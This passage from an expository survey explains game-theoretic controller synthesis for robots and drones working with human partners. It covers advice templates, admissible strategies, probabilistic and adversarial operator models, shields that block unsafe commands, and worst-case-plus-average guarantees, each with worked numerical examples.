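| Co-live action | take it only finitely many times | leaving a pallet in the aisle, if the aisle must at some point become clear and stay clear |
| Live group | if play keeps returning to the states where these actions are available, keep taking at least one of them | stepping out of the cell, if the robot has to wait while the worker stands there |

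For the parcel robot itself, a live group containing only *cross* is enough. The robot may wait any number of times, as long as it always crosses again later.

To compute a template, the algorithm first turns the task into a *parity game*. Every state has a number, and a run succeeds if the highest number that keeps recurring is even. In the block game, states with one of the seven good arrangements are numbered 2 and all others 1, so a run succeeds exactly when good arrangements keep recurring. The algorithm then collects the constraints using a modified version of a standard method for parity games.

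*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* uses a later extension that computes two templates together, Πᵣ for the robot and Πₕ for the person. They have two properties:

(i) In every run that satisfies the robot's task, the person's actions comply with Πₕ.

(ii) If the robot follows Πᵣ and the person's actions comply with Πₕ, the run satisfies the robot's task.

By (i), Πₕ contains only requirements that the person must meet for the robot to succeed. By (ii), meeting them is sufficient. A robot that follows Πᵣ therefore succeeds exactly when the person complies with Πₕ. This is a worst-case guarantee over all compliant people.

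The demands on the person depend on the state of the board. When removing the centre block would be enough to turn the current arrangement into a good one, Πₕ requires the person to remove it eventually if the situation keeps recurring. It does not require this every time, and it does not forbid diagonals.

### When the robot gives advice

At run time, the robot picks at random among the actions that Πᵣ allows. The paper calls this adaptation, although the robot does not infer the person's goal. If the robot has been aiming for the four corners and the person keeps filling the centre, play returns to the same states, and the random choice eventually leads towards an arrangement that includes the diagonal. This may take a while, because the robot does not favour moves that have worked before.

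Random choice also slightly changes the form of the guarantee. A robot that picks at random could in principle miss every action in a live group forever, but this has probability zero if each action keeps a fixed chance of being picked. As with the snowball thrower's coin, this result requires no assumption about the other player.

The robot warns the person against an unsafe action whenever one is available. It also tracks how often the person takes a co-live action or passes over a live group. Once the frequency of these violations exceeds a threshold α, the robot gives advice on these choices from the next step on, and it stops when the frequency drops below α again.

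With a threshold of 0.07 and a count that runs from the start, a person with 7 violations in 100 moves gets no advice. An eighth violation in those 100 moves would trigger it, and the person would then need 15 moves without a violation to bring the frequency below 0.07. With a threshold of 0, advice starts after the first violation and never stops, because a frequency cannot fall below zero.

The threshold does not measure whether the person complies with Πₕ. Someone who passes over a live group nine times out of ten and takes one of its actions the tenth time complies, because Πₕ only requires that they keep taking such actions, yet the robot will advise them at any of the thresholds the paper tests. Conversely, someone who takes a co-live action on 1% of moves forever breaks the template, but at a threshold of 7% the robot never advises them, and its task may fail. For live groups, the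 threshold mainly controls how long the robot tolerates slow progress.

Unsafe actions need the stricter treatment. Under the paper's guarantee, the robot succeeds if the person *eventually* follows the advice. That is enough for the centre block, which the person can remove later. But a single unsafe action, such as one that causes a collision, makes success impossible. The guarantee therefore holds only if the person follows every warning about unsafe actions, as with the hard advice at the bench.

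### The block grid and the kitchen

The researchers built the block game with a Franka Emika Panda robot arm, which places blue blocks while the person places red ones. The model has about 7,000 states, and the computer took about 6 seconds to construct the parity game and the templates before play began. When the person blocks progress, a display suggests a move, such as removing the block in the centre. The experiment shows that the method can run on a physical robot. The paper reports no success rates for the experiment and no study of how people responded.

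The measurements come from *Overcooked-AI*, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare and deliver soups, which researchers often use to test cooperation. This model has about 68,000 states, and computing the templates took about 3 minutes. A program that chose actions at random with fixed probabilities played the human cook. Each cook had to keep making soups that matched its own recipe, which the other did not know.

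The experiment used three pairs of recipes and thresholds from 0 to 0.10. A run ended when the cooks had delivered ten soups or after 500 moves, and the researchers repeated each run ten times.

| Recipes | Robot's recipe | Human's recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3 onions | 3 onions | Both recipes satisfied throughout, with no advice |
| Compatible | at least 2 onions | at most 2 onions | Human's recipe always satisfied; robot's more than 70% of the time even at the higher thresholds; both together up to 95% with more frequent advice |
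| Incompatible | 3 onions | 2 onions | No soup satisfies both; at a threshold of 0.07, each recipe satisfied about 50% of the time |

(The paper defines these percentages as shares of delivered soups but describes some of them as shares of runs.)

When the recipes were identical, random choice among the allowed actions was enough, whereas a robot that insisted on its own way of making the soup might have had to correct the human repeatedly. When the recipes were compatible, a two-onion soup suited both cooks, but the human could also make a soup with fewer onions. Advice made this less common.

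In the hardest case, where the recipes are incompatible, the cooks ended up taking turns. This can satisfy both because each task requires only that its own soup be made again and again, so other soups can be made in between. Raising the threshold shifted the balance towards the human's soup, because the robot then allowed more obstruction before giving advice.

The guarantee does not include the even split measured at 0.07. A robot that got its soup once in every thousand deliveries, forever, would also satisfy its formal task. There is also no reason to expect 0.07 to be the right threshold elsewhere, because it depends on how often the simulated cook got in the way and how readily it followed advice. The paper does not describe how the simulated cook responded to advice. A real cook might ignore the first few messages, or become annoyed and ignore all of them.

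Schuppe and colleagues tested their advice on people, who preferred the robot that advised less often. Their method handles finite tasks, and its robot follows a strategy fixed in advance. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* argues that such a robot would give advice even when the two recipes are identical, because it cannot change its own plan to fit the human's. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. It explains that a comparison would have meant replacing its endless tasks with finite ones, which would have removed what it set out to study. The evidence that a flexible robot needs to give less advice comes from simulation, and no experiment has yet tested this together with people's preference for less advice.

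### Trying without a promise

A robot can also do its best without giving the person any advice. In an example from *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024), a robot has to build an arch from two supporting boxes and a block on top. The person may put any block back where it came from, so no strategy guarantees an arch. The usual synthesis algorithm would report failure, although most people would presumably let the robot finish.

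Muvvala and colleagues compare strategies by cost, such as the energy the robot spends, and assign infinite cost to a run that never reaches the goal. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy has an equal or lower cost against every behaviour of the person and a lower cost against at least one. This is the counterpart of a best-effort strategy, with costs in place of success and failure. For the arch, moving a cylinder has a cost of two units and moving a box has a cost of one, so the lowest-cost plans put a box on top. The two arches are equally good under the best-effort criterion.

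Admissible strategies always exist, but some of them are very risky. In one small game, the robot can guarantee reaching its goal at a cost of at most 10. It can also take a route that costs 1 if the other player helps, but on which it may never reach the goal otherwise. The risky route is admissible because no safer strategy does as well when the other player helps. Muvvala and colleagues therefore also define *admissible winning* strategies, under which the robot never gives up a guarantee of success once it has one, but still takes advantage of any help.

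They illustrate the difference on a grid where a robot must reach a goal without meeting another agent. With 5 moves, the robot can succeed only if the other agent keeps out of the way. With 12 moves, it is certain to arrive if it goes around. An admissible winning strategy then goes around, while a merely admissible one may still try the short way.

Where no guarantee exists, admissibility demands very little. Let h be the history of play so far, a(h) the lowest total cost that the robot can guarantee, and c(h, σ) the total cost of strategy σ if the person helps as much as possible. A strategy is admissible if and only if, at each of the robot's turns, either

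c(h, σ) < a(h)

or σ costs exactly a(h) whatever the person does, and no strategy with the same guarantee could ever cost less. If the person can always obstruct the robot, a(h) is infinite, and every strategy that might still succeed with help passes the first test. This includes strategies that let the person ruin the task beyond repair when a more careful one would not.

Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, narrow the choice with three ranked aims. The robot should guarantee its task if it can, while remaining open to cooperation. If it cannot, it should make sure that the task always remains possible to complete. If it can do neither, it should choose the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost, assuming that the person does not consistently take the worst possible action. An algorithm can find such a strategy in polynomial time. For the arch, the second aim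 favours a building order that always leaves the arch possible to finish.

The objection that *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* raises to precomputed strategies also applies to these methods. It applies less to the 2024 algorithm of Muvvala and colleagues, which returns all admissible strategies within a given budget, so a robot could in principle switch among them. The larger difference is that when the person keeps undoing the robot's work, a robot following a template eventually tells the person what it needs, while an admissible robot keeps trying without telling them.

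For an arch, the worst result is wasted energy. The same ranking is riskier for the parcel robot, which has to deliver without a collision. The robot cannot guarantee delivery, and it can rule out a collision only by giving up every chance of delivering. Applied as stated, the ranking then leaves the robot with only the last aim, so it crosses, which works only if the worker stays out. Whether that risk is reasonable depends on how often workers enter, which the model does not include.

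## The surveillance drone: an operator described by probabilities

Whether the parcel robot should risk a crossing depends on how often workers enter the cell. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses such probabilities to model a person who operates a surveillance drone. It also models the drone in a game where the operator may choose any road, so the two approaches can be compared. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the study as a worked example.

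### The road network

The drone photographs targets at six waypoints, w1 to w6. The roads between them pass through nine road points, r1 to r9. Some stretches lie in *restricted operating zones*, where flying may be dangerous or an enemy is more likely to detect the drone. Because the angle of approach affects the picture, the model also has eight points around each waypoint, one every 45 degrees. This gives 6 + 9 + 48 = 63 possible positions for the drone.

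Missions like this normally need one person to fly the drone and another to steer its camera. Here the drone does most of the flying, and one operator steers the camera. If a picture is poor, the operator asks the drone to circle the waypoint again, or *loiter*, for another attempt. The operator also chooses which road the drone takes when it leaves the *checkpoints* w2, w5 and w6, while the drone chooses at the other waypoints.

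### Workload and fatigue

The probabilistic version is a Markov decision process. The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. The chance of a good picture is pₗ under low workload and pₕ, which is no larger, under high workload. Both fall when the operator gets tired:

p(k) = p(0) if k < T

p(k) = f · p(0) if k ≥ T

Here k is the number of camera tasks since the mission began, T is the *fatigue threshold* and f is the *discount*. A more proficient operator has higher starting values p(0).

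In one of the paper's settings, with starting values of 0.9 and 0.8, a threshold of 10 and a discount of 0.7, a fresh operator gets a good picture 85% of the time and a tired one just under 60%. The fresh operator therefore needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint, and the tired one about 1.7. Each extra loiter takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 time units per waypoint, compared with 60 for flying a single road segment.

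Missions were shorter when operators tired later, started out more accurate or lost less accuracy. But the operator's choice of roads at the checkpoints affected mission length much more than fatigue or accuracy did.

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and describe their parameters as "fictional numbers". They chose values that fit general trends in research on human performance. In one study of long watch-keeping tasks, for example, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. A discount of 0.7 is therefore plausible, though a real operator's accuracy is unlikely to drop all at once at the tenth picture. They suggest taking the probabilities for road choices from training logs, or from a library of each operator's habits at different types of junction.

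### The best route for each operator

In one mission, the drone starts at w1 and has to cover w1, w2 and w6 on as little fuel as possible. Each move to a neighbouring point costs one unit. The best route depends on who is operating:

| Operator | Choices at checkpoints | Best route | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, always avoids restricted zones | r5 at w2, r2 at w6 | w1, r1, r2, w6, r2, r1, w1, r9, w2 | 8 |
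| More likely to enter zones, perhaps from overload or poor training | r7 at w2, r3 at w6 | w1, r9, w2, r7, r8 (in a zone), w6 | 5 |

For the less careful operator, the drone flies to w2 first because the operator will then send it on the shorter route through the zone. This plan relies on the operator's dangerous habit to save three units of fuel, because the algorithm minimises only fuel.

Feng and colleagues therefore also compute *Pareto curves*, which show the compromises between two aims where one can improve only if the other gets worse. For an operator with starting accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and enters a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether takes at least 1,040 time units. The safer plan takes 640 more time units to avoid 0.75 visits, or about 850 per visit avoided, enough to fly 14 road segments. Choosing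 between the two plans by coin toss before take-off would average 720 time units and 0.375 visits, and the curve may contain a better compromise.

The expected count of zero visits is more robust than the other figures, because it means that no possible mission in the model enters a zone. This remains true if the operator's probabilities change, as long as the operator takes only roads that had a nonzero probability in the model. The 400 and 1,040 time units and the 0.75 visits depend on the exact probabilities.

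Someone still has to decide how much extra time it is worth spending to avoid a zone visit. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that Feng also co-wrote, represents people's preferences as intervals instead of exact weights. If the fast plan and the safe plan were the only ones, an operator willing to spend between 500 and 800 time units to avoid one visit should get the fast plan. If the range were 500 to 1,200, either plan could be right, so the controller should keep both available. In the paper's experiments, more uncertainty about preferences led to more permissive controllers. In its online study of 100 people, participants preferred controllers based on human preferences to arbitrary ones and were more satisfied with controllers that left several options open.

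### An operator who may choose any road

An operator may redirect the drone for reasons that don't appear in any training log, such as an emergency elsewhere. The game version therefore lets the operator choose freely among the roads at checkpoints and the angles at every waypoint, while workload, fatigue and picture quality remain random. The resulting stochastic game takes the worst case over the operator's decisions and the average over their mistakes.

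An unrestricted operator can send the drone from w2 to w6, then to w5 and back to w2, forever. All three are checkpoints, so the drone never chooses a road out of the loop. If the mission is to cover all six waypoints, the drone never completes it.

Feng and colleagues consider this unrealistic and add a *delegation probability* p. At each checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with probability p, and otherwise picks any road. Let E be the expected number of checkpoints up to and including the first one where the operator delegates. The drone passes one checkpoint in any case, and with probability 1 − p it then has the same wait ahead of it as before:

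E = 1 + (1 − p) · E, which gives E = 1/p

The expected number is 2 for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 0.1. A single delegated choice may not be enough, because the operator can send the drone back at the next checkpoint. If the drone needs two delegated choices in a row, the expected number of checkpoints is (1 + p)/p², which grows much faster as p falls:

| Delegation probability | Expected checkpoints until one delegated choice | Expected checkpoints until two in a row | Chance of no delegation at ten checkpoints |
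|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 14 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 110 | 35% |

The delegation probability does not depend on which roads the operator prefers, so the same value can be used for different maps. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring it during training or past missions. But it is still an assumption about how a person behaves, and the calculation uses the same probability at every checkpoint. An operator who always delegates at w2 and w5 but never at w6 has a high average delegation rate, yet a drone that needs to choose the road at w6 would wait forever.

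The game version was tested on the mission that covers w1, w2 and w6. If the drone flies to w6 first, it can then reach w2 directly only by r8. When the operator delegates, the drone can take r8. Otherwise, in the worst case, the operator picks r2 or r3 and the mission takes longer. As the delegation probability rose, the expected mission time fell. When the drone also had to avoid restricted zones, a lower delegation probability meant a longer mission for the same reduction in zone visits. More accurate camera work again saved time by reducing loitering.

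For an operator who never delegates, Feng and colleagues report about 3,500 time units, almost nine times as long as the fastest plan in the probabilistic version. They compare this figure with results for the three-waypoint mission. Such an operator can keep the drone in a loop forever, but the figure is still finite because the loop passes through both w2 and w6 and so does not block that mission.

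### Limits on obstruction

Another way to rule out endless loops is to assume that the operator is *fair*. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2021) defines a fair operator as one who, in any of their states that play visits infinitely often, takes every available option infinitely often. To check whether fairness guarantees that a game ends, an algorithm can replace the operator with one who picks every option with equal probability, because the game ends against every fair operator exactly when it is certain to end against this random one.

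The method is applied to an adapted version of the drone mission, in which the operator could also keep the drone at one waypoint forever in the hope of a better picture. Fairness excludes this but sets no time limit, so a fair operator could still ask for a thousand more pictures before letting the drone go. For a mission that has to finish by the evening, a delegation probability is more useful because it yields an expected waiting time.

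Castro and colleagues also keep the delegation probability at checkpoints. Their drone earns rewards for taking successful pictures at waypoints it has not yet visited. On nine randomly generated maps, raising the delegation probability from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the expected reward by between 2% and 45%, depending on the map. An engineer can thus use the same probability on every map, but cannot assume that a more cooperative operator will help equally on all of them.

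Designers of robots that handle objects beside a person face the same choice of model. In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) argue that a purely adversarial model of the person makes the robot too pessimistic, while a purely probabilistic model treats the person as mechanical, although real people have aims of their own. They also object to a common repair, which is to allow the person at most k interventions, say 30. After the thirtieth, a robot built on this assumption acts as if the person will never interfere again, but they point out that someone who has already interfered 30 times is arguably more likely to do it again.

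They replace the fixed limit with either of two weaker assumptions. The engineer can limit the ratio of human to robot actions, for example to one human action for every two by the robot. If the ratio were one to one, the person could undo everything the robot does, and the robot could not guarantee to finish. Or the engineer can assume a fixed chance that the person stops intervening for good. Their benchmarks set this chance at 5% in every state, so the expected wait is 20 states, by the same formula as for delegation. This is a stronger assumption than delegation, since a person who has stopped never intervenes again, whereas a drone operator who delegates one choice may make the next.

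In a physical experiment, a robot plays noughts and crosses against a person, and either may accidentally put a marker in a cell next to the intended one. When the robot maximises its own chance of winning, it favours crowded parts of the board, where a slip has fewer empty cells to land in. When it minimises the person's chance of winning, it leaves empty cells around the person's best move, so that the person is more likely to miss. Ordinary game-playing methods do not model slips, and a Markov decision process does not model the other player's aims, so neither would find these tactics. The method needs a lot of time and memory, though. With five objects and nine locations, the model had 2.3 million states and the computer took more than eleven minutes to find a strategy. With ten locations, the program that builds the model ran out of memory.

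### When the distribution is wrong

A plan that is optimal for an inaccurate model of the operator can be worse than a plan that relies less on the operator's habits. Suppose a drone can take a route that avoids all checkpoints and uses 8 units of fuel. Another route leads through a checkpoint, where the operator picks a short road with probability q, for a total of 5 units, and otherwise a detour, for a total of 12. The checkpoint route uses 12 − 7q units on average, so it is better if q is above 4/7, or about 57%.

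If the estimate of q from the training logs is 80%, the drone takes the checkpoint route, where it should use 6.4 units on average. If q is really 70%, the average rises to 7.1, but the checkpoint route is still the better choice. If q is 40%, the average is 9.2, and the drone would have used less on average on the other route. Errors in the estimated probability of entering a restricted zone affect safety directly. If an operator picks a road through a restricted zone 30% of the time instead of the estimated 10%, the expected number of visits to the zone from that checkpoint triples.

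Feng and colleagues propose planning for a set of distributions, which they call an *admissible operating region*. At a checkpoint with three roads, all possible distributions form a triangle, and each corner stands for always taking one particular road. The unrestricted game uses the whole triangle, and the probabilistic version uses a single point inside it. A region between these extremes bounds the worst case and gives a guarantee for every operator whose habits stay inside it. It can also cover a group of operators, which avoids planning for an average that fits none of them.

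In the fuel example, if the engineer knows only that q lies between 50% and 80%, the checkpoint route could use as much as 8.5 units of fuel on average, so the drone should avoid it. If more observations narrow the range to between 60% and 80%, the worst case falls to 7.8 units and the checkpoint route becomes the better choice. Feng and colleagues suggest guiding data collection by finding the corner of the region that most harms the mission, studying whether operators really behave like that, and repeating the process.

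Learning a distribution precisely takes a lot of data. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, built operator models from the commands of five people steering a simulated wheelchair and three people flying a simulated drone. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the goals that best explain a person's choices. To estimate the probability of completing the task to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, they need 1,060 demonstrations. The number follows from a standard statistical bound:

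n = ln(2/0.01) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 1,060

Halving the permitted error to 0.025 would take about 4,240. The bound also assumes that all of the person's commands are meant to complete the task. It applies only to the person who gave the demonstrations, and only while that person's habits stay the same. The fatigue in the drone study would violate that condition.

Their controller combines the person's commands with its own and changes the person's behaviour as little as the safety requirement allows. It does not exploit the person's habits to save fuel. One wheelchair user's learned strategy reached the target without a crash with probability 0.546, below the required 0.7. The controller met the requirement without changing the probability of any action by more than about 0.03.

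Cubuktepe and colleagues altered the learned model of the drone operator to see how errors in it would affect the computed strategy. Changing the operator's choice probabilities by up to 0.1 changed the strategy by up to 0.17 when the required probability of mission success was 0.7, and by up to 0.27 when it was 0.9. A small error in the operator model can therefore cause a larger change in the controller's strategy.

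### Correcting the operator's commands

A *shield* blocks or replaces any command that would endanger safety, so it does not need a probability distribution over operator behaviour. Laura Humphrey and Ufuk Topcu, who co-wrote the drone study, also worked on shields for drone operators. Their example mission has six rules, including that the drone must leave a restricted zone within two time steps and must return to its landing site within ten steps once the battery is low.

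*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) places the shield after the operator and an automatic planner, so that it can overwrite their commands. As a result, the drone may not be where the planner's commands require it to be. Suppose the operator wants to watch location 12, which lies in a restricted zone. After two time steps, the shield overrides the command to stay and sends the drone to location 15. The planner still plans as if the drone were at 12 and orders it to fly to 13, which it cannot reach directly from 15, so the shield has to intervene again. If the operator keeps changing the destination, these interventions can continue forever.

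No shield can therefore guarantee to return control within a fixed number of steps on this mission. Humphrey and colleagues use an *admissible* shield, which returns control as soon as possible if the operator cooperates, for example by ordering the drone to wait while it catches up. The six rules hold whatever the operator does.

*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) places the shield before the operator instead. At every step, the shield removes only the unsafe waypoints from the list on the screen, and the operator chooses from the rest. A waypoint is unsafe if, after the drone flies there, unlucky sensor reports or a low battery could make it impossible to keep all the rules. This is like a guideline at the assembly bench, except that the operator cannot disobey it.

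When the drone has spent two time steps in the zone and is at location 11, it can stay there or move to 3, 10 or 12. The shield disables 11 and 12, which lie in the zone, and leaves 3 and 10. To explain this to the operator, Könighofer and colleagues compute an *unsafe core*, a smallest set of rules that alone makes the waypoint unsafe. Here the rule about leaving the zone is enough, so the operator does not have to read about the battery. For more complicated cases, they propose showing a sequence of events that would lead from the forbidden choice to a violation.

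Finding these explanations requires a separate shield for every subset of the rules, but the reported computing times stay below 13 seconds for combinations of up to four rules. The researchers ran the shield in a flight simulator but report no trial with operators, so it is unclear whether people under pressure would understand or accept the explanations.

A shield, unlike the delegation probability, does not stop an operator from cycling through safe waypoints without ever finishing the mission. Similarly, preventing accidents in the blocks example did not get the blocks arranged. Only the rules with deadlines, such as the one requiring a return to the landing site, force some progress.

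The shield's protection also depends on how good its rules are. Feng and colleagues left the operator's choices open partly to let the operator respond to situations missing from the model. If another aircraft blocks the way out of a restricted zone, the safest choice may be to stay there for a third time step, but the shield will have removed that option from the screen.

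## A delivery with a deadline: a guaranteed limit and a good average together

The drone study made one plan for an operator with known habits and a separate plan for an operator who may choose any road. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) ask for a single strategy that handles both. It must stay within a limit whatever the opponent does, and do well on average against an opponent whose choices follow probabilities the engineer has stated. They call this *beyond worst-case synthesis*.

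Randour uses the journey to work as an example. The car takes 33 minutes on average but 71 in heavy traffic, and the bicycle always takes 45. Someone who has to arrive within an hour cannot risk the car, but they can go to the station and return home for the bicycle if the train is delayed three times in a row. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37, eight fewer than the bicycle.

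A delivery robot can use the same method. Suppose it has to deliver a parcel within 15 minutes. It can take a fenced detour, which always takes 10 minutes, or go to a cell it shares with a worker and check whether the cell is free. Each check takes 1 minute and finds the cell free with probability 0.8, and crossing then takes 2 minutes. The robot locks the cell before it crosses, so nobody can get hurt and only the delivery time is at stake.

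Let T(k) be the expected delivery time if the robot makes at most k checks and then takes the detour. The first check costs 1 minute. With probability 0.8 the robot then crosses in 2 minutes, and with probability 0.2 it has k − 1 checks left:

T(k) = 1 + 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · T(k − 1) = 2.6 + 0.2 · T(k − 1), with T(0) = 10

| Checks before the detour | Longest possible time (minutes) | Expected time (minutes) |
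|---|---|---|
| 0 (always detour) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.304 |
| 4 | 14 | 3.261 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.252 |
| no limit (check for ever) | none | 3.25 |

The last value solves T = 2.6 + 0.2 · T. The deadline allows at most five checks, which bring the average to within a fraction of a second of the best possible. Most of the gain comes from the early checks. The first saves 5.4 minutes on average, and the fifth saves about half a second.

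Guaranteeing the deadline is worthwhile because the 0.8 probability that the cell is free at each check may be wrong. If it is right and the checks are independent, the guarantee is hardly needed. A robot that keeps checking indefinitely is late only if it finds the cell occupied 13 times in a row, which happens about once in 1.2 billion deliveries.

### When the probabilities are wrong

If the cell is free with some other probability q, the same reasoning gives T(k) = 1 + 2q + (1 − q) · T(k − 1). For a robot that makes up to five checks:

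| True probability that the cell is free | Expected time (minutes) | Longest possible time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.25 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 4.19 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 7.98 | 15 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 12.7 | 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 |

The limit holds in every row because its proof doesn't use q. The average depends on q, and when q is below 0.125 the robot would do better to take the detour at once. (A check takes 1 minute and a free cell saves 8, so checking shortens the average delivery only if 8q is more than 1.) Even then, the average cannot exceed 15 minutes, because no delivery takes longer than that.

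An accurate frequency can also be misleading. Suppose the worker occupies the cell throughout 20% of deliveries and the cell is free on the rest. A log of first checks would still show the cell free 80% of the time. Checking up to five times before taking the detour now takes 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 15 = 5.4 minutes on average, whereas checking once and taking the detour if the cell is occupied takes 4.6. Both strategies meet the deadline, but a robot that kept checking until the cell was free would fail to deliver one parcel in five.

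Bruyère and colleagues let the stated opponent have a finite memory, so an engineer who knows about the long jobs can include them in the model, and the algorithm would then allow only one check. An engineer who is unsure could choose two checks. Compared with five checks, this adds about a quarter of a minute if the checks are independent and saves 0.6 minutes if the worker stays put.

The limit still depends on the rest of the model. If a trolley blocks the detour, the robot can be late under any of these strategies.

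### Meeting the deadline first

For tasks with a deadline, Bruyère and colleagues look for a strategy σ with two properties:

*Limit:* for every opponent strategy, and every run that can result, the total cost is less than μ.

*Average:* against the stated opponent, the expected total cost is less than ν.

Both inequalities are strict, so "within 15 minutes" becomes μ = 16 when the model counts whole minutes. The engineer might choose ν = 3.3, which the robot can meet with four or five checks but not with three.

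The algorithm first enforces the time limit. It makes a copy of every state for each possible elapsed time, from 0 to 15 minutes, and one more copy for "too late". It then works backwards from the deliveries that arrive on time, as the algorithm for safety games works backwards from the collision. Here, though, it collects the states from which the *controller* can force success, and it deletes all the others.

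After 5 minutes at the cell, taking the detour would still meet the deadline. If a sixth check then found the cell occupied, the detour would arrive at 16 minutes, which is too late. The algorithm therefore removes the sixth check and leaves only the detour. At 4 minutes or earlier, it keeps both options.

The reduced game contains exactly the strategies that meet the limit. The algorithm can now replace the opponent's free choices with the stated probabilities and minimise the expected time without risking the deadline. The robot therefore keeps checking as long as a check is available, because the expected time remaining is then less than the 10 minutes the detour takes.

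The resulting strategy needs memory. The robot is at the same cell after two minutes and after five, but it should check again at two minutes and leave at five. A strategy based only on the robot's position would have to do the same thing both times. Choosing by coin toss would not guarantee the limit, because the coin could come up "check" every time, and the limit must hold even on runs of probability zero. In the reduced game the elapsed time is part of the state, so a clock is all the memory the robot needs.

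This memory makes the problem harder to compute. The number of copies grows with the numerical value of the deadline, so the same 15 minutes measured in milliseconds would need about 900,000 copies of every state. The algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning it is fast only when the numbers in the problem are small. A much better one is unlikely, because the problem is NP-hard. The proof constructs a problem in which items are picked at random and their sizes added up, and the controller may take a faster route only if the total is small enough. The controller's expected travel time then depends on how many of the possible sets of items have a small enough total, and counting those sets is hard.

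### When there is nothing to improve

With a deadline of 9 minutes, no strategy guarantees that the parcel robot will be on time, because the worker could keep the cell occupied and the detour takes 10 minutes. The algorithm therefore deletes the starting state and stops, even though the robot would usually need only 3 minutes. The engineer has to extend the deadline or, as at the assembly bench, restrict the worker.

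With a deadline of 10 minutes, only the immediate detour meets it, so the algorithm returns the detour, with an average of 10 minutes. Extending the deadline by one minute would lower the average to 4.6, so it is worth computing the best average for several deadlines before choosing one.

The earlier parcel robot had neither a lock nor a detour, so its only safe strategy was to wait forever. Beyond-worst-case synthesis also cannot help this robot, because the method chooses only among strategies that already satisfy the limit.

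### Work without an end

A robot that works indefinitely has no final total, so the engineer can instead set a limit and a target for its mean payoff, the long-run average per step. The two-stage method for deadlines does not work here. A strategy can always make up for a finite run of losses later, so no early mistake rules it out, and the algorithm has no simple list of acceptable strategies from which to pick the best.

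Bruyère and colleagues illustrate their solution with a controller that repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The cautious loop earns 1 on each step. The risky loop earns 0 and then either 9 or −1, with equal probability, which is 2 per step on average. An opponent who always picks −1 would reduce this to −½, and the controller has to keep its long-run average above 0 against every opponent. It alternates between two phases:

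(a) Follow the strategy with the best average for K steps, and add up the payoffs.

(b) If the sum is positive, return to (a). Otherwise, for L steps, follow the strategy with the best worst case, then return to (a).

With K = L = 2, the controller goes round the risky loop once. If it earns 9, it does so again. If it earns −1, it goes round the cautious loop before the next attempt. In the worst case it loses every time and averages (0 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = ¼ per step. Against the stated opponent, half of all rounds take 2 steps and earn 9, while the other half take 4 steps and earn 1, so the average is

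(½ · 9 + ½ · 1) / (½ · 2 + ½ · 4) = 5/3

Alternating between the loops would also guarantee ¼, but it would average only 1.5 because the controller would play safe even after a win. The strategy has to remember the sum to avoid this.

Longer phases raise the average further. With K = 6 and L = 4, the controller needs the cautious loop only after three losses in a row, which has probability 1/8. Its average rises to about 1.92, and its worst case falls to 1/10, which is still above 0. As K grows, the chance of needing phase (b) shrinks exponentially, while L has to grow only in proportion to K, so the average can get as close to 2 as the engineer likes. With finite memory it cannot reach 2, because the controller keeps spending some fixed share of time in the cautious loop.

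In a larger game, the controller first has to reach a suitable region. The algorithm finds the regions where the controller can stay forever if the opponent behaves as stated. It keeps those where the controller could also meet the limit without leaving, and sends the controller to the best of them. One region in the paper's main example offers an average of 4, more than any other, but an opponent could make the controller earn −1 there repeatedly. A controller with finite memory can pass through this region but must eventually leave it.

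The stated probabilities may also leave out a move that a person could make. Bruyère and colleagues allow for this by including possible moves with probability zero in the model. If the opponent makes such a move, the controller switches to the worst-case strategy to protect the limit. This switch does not lower the expected value, because it has probability zero in the model. If real people make the move every week, the controller will spend much of its time using the worst-case strategy, and the actual average will be lower than the computed one.

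Asking for both a limit and an average makes the problem with deadlines harder, but for the mean payoff it changes little except the memory:

| | Limit only | Average only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | polynomial time | polynomial time | pseudo-polynomial time, NP-hard |
| Mean payoff | NP ∩ coNP | polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Memory needed | none | none | can grow in proportion to the numbers in the problem |

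A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if every "yes" answer and every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the mean-payoff limit alone, but finding one would make the combined problem solvable in polynomial time too.

### An eventual delivery instead of a deadline

Recent work often replaces the deadline with a condition on the whole run. Suppose the robot no longer has to arrive within 15 minutes but must still deliver in every possible run. It cannot keep checking for ever, because the worker might never leave. It can take the detour after any fixed number of checks, but one more check would always make the expected time slightly shorter. As the number of checks grows, the expected time approaches 3.25 minutes, but no permitted strategy reaches it.

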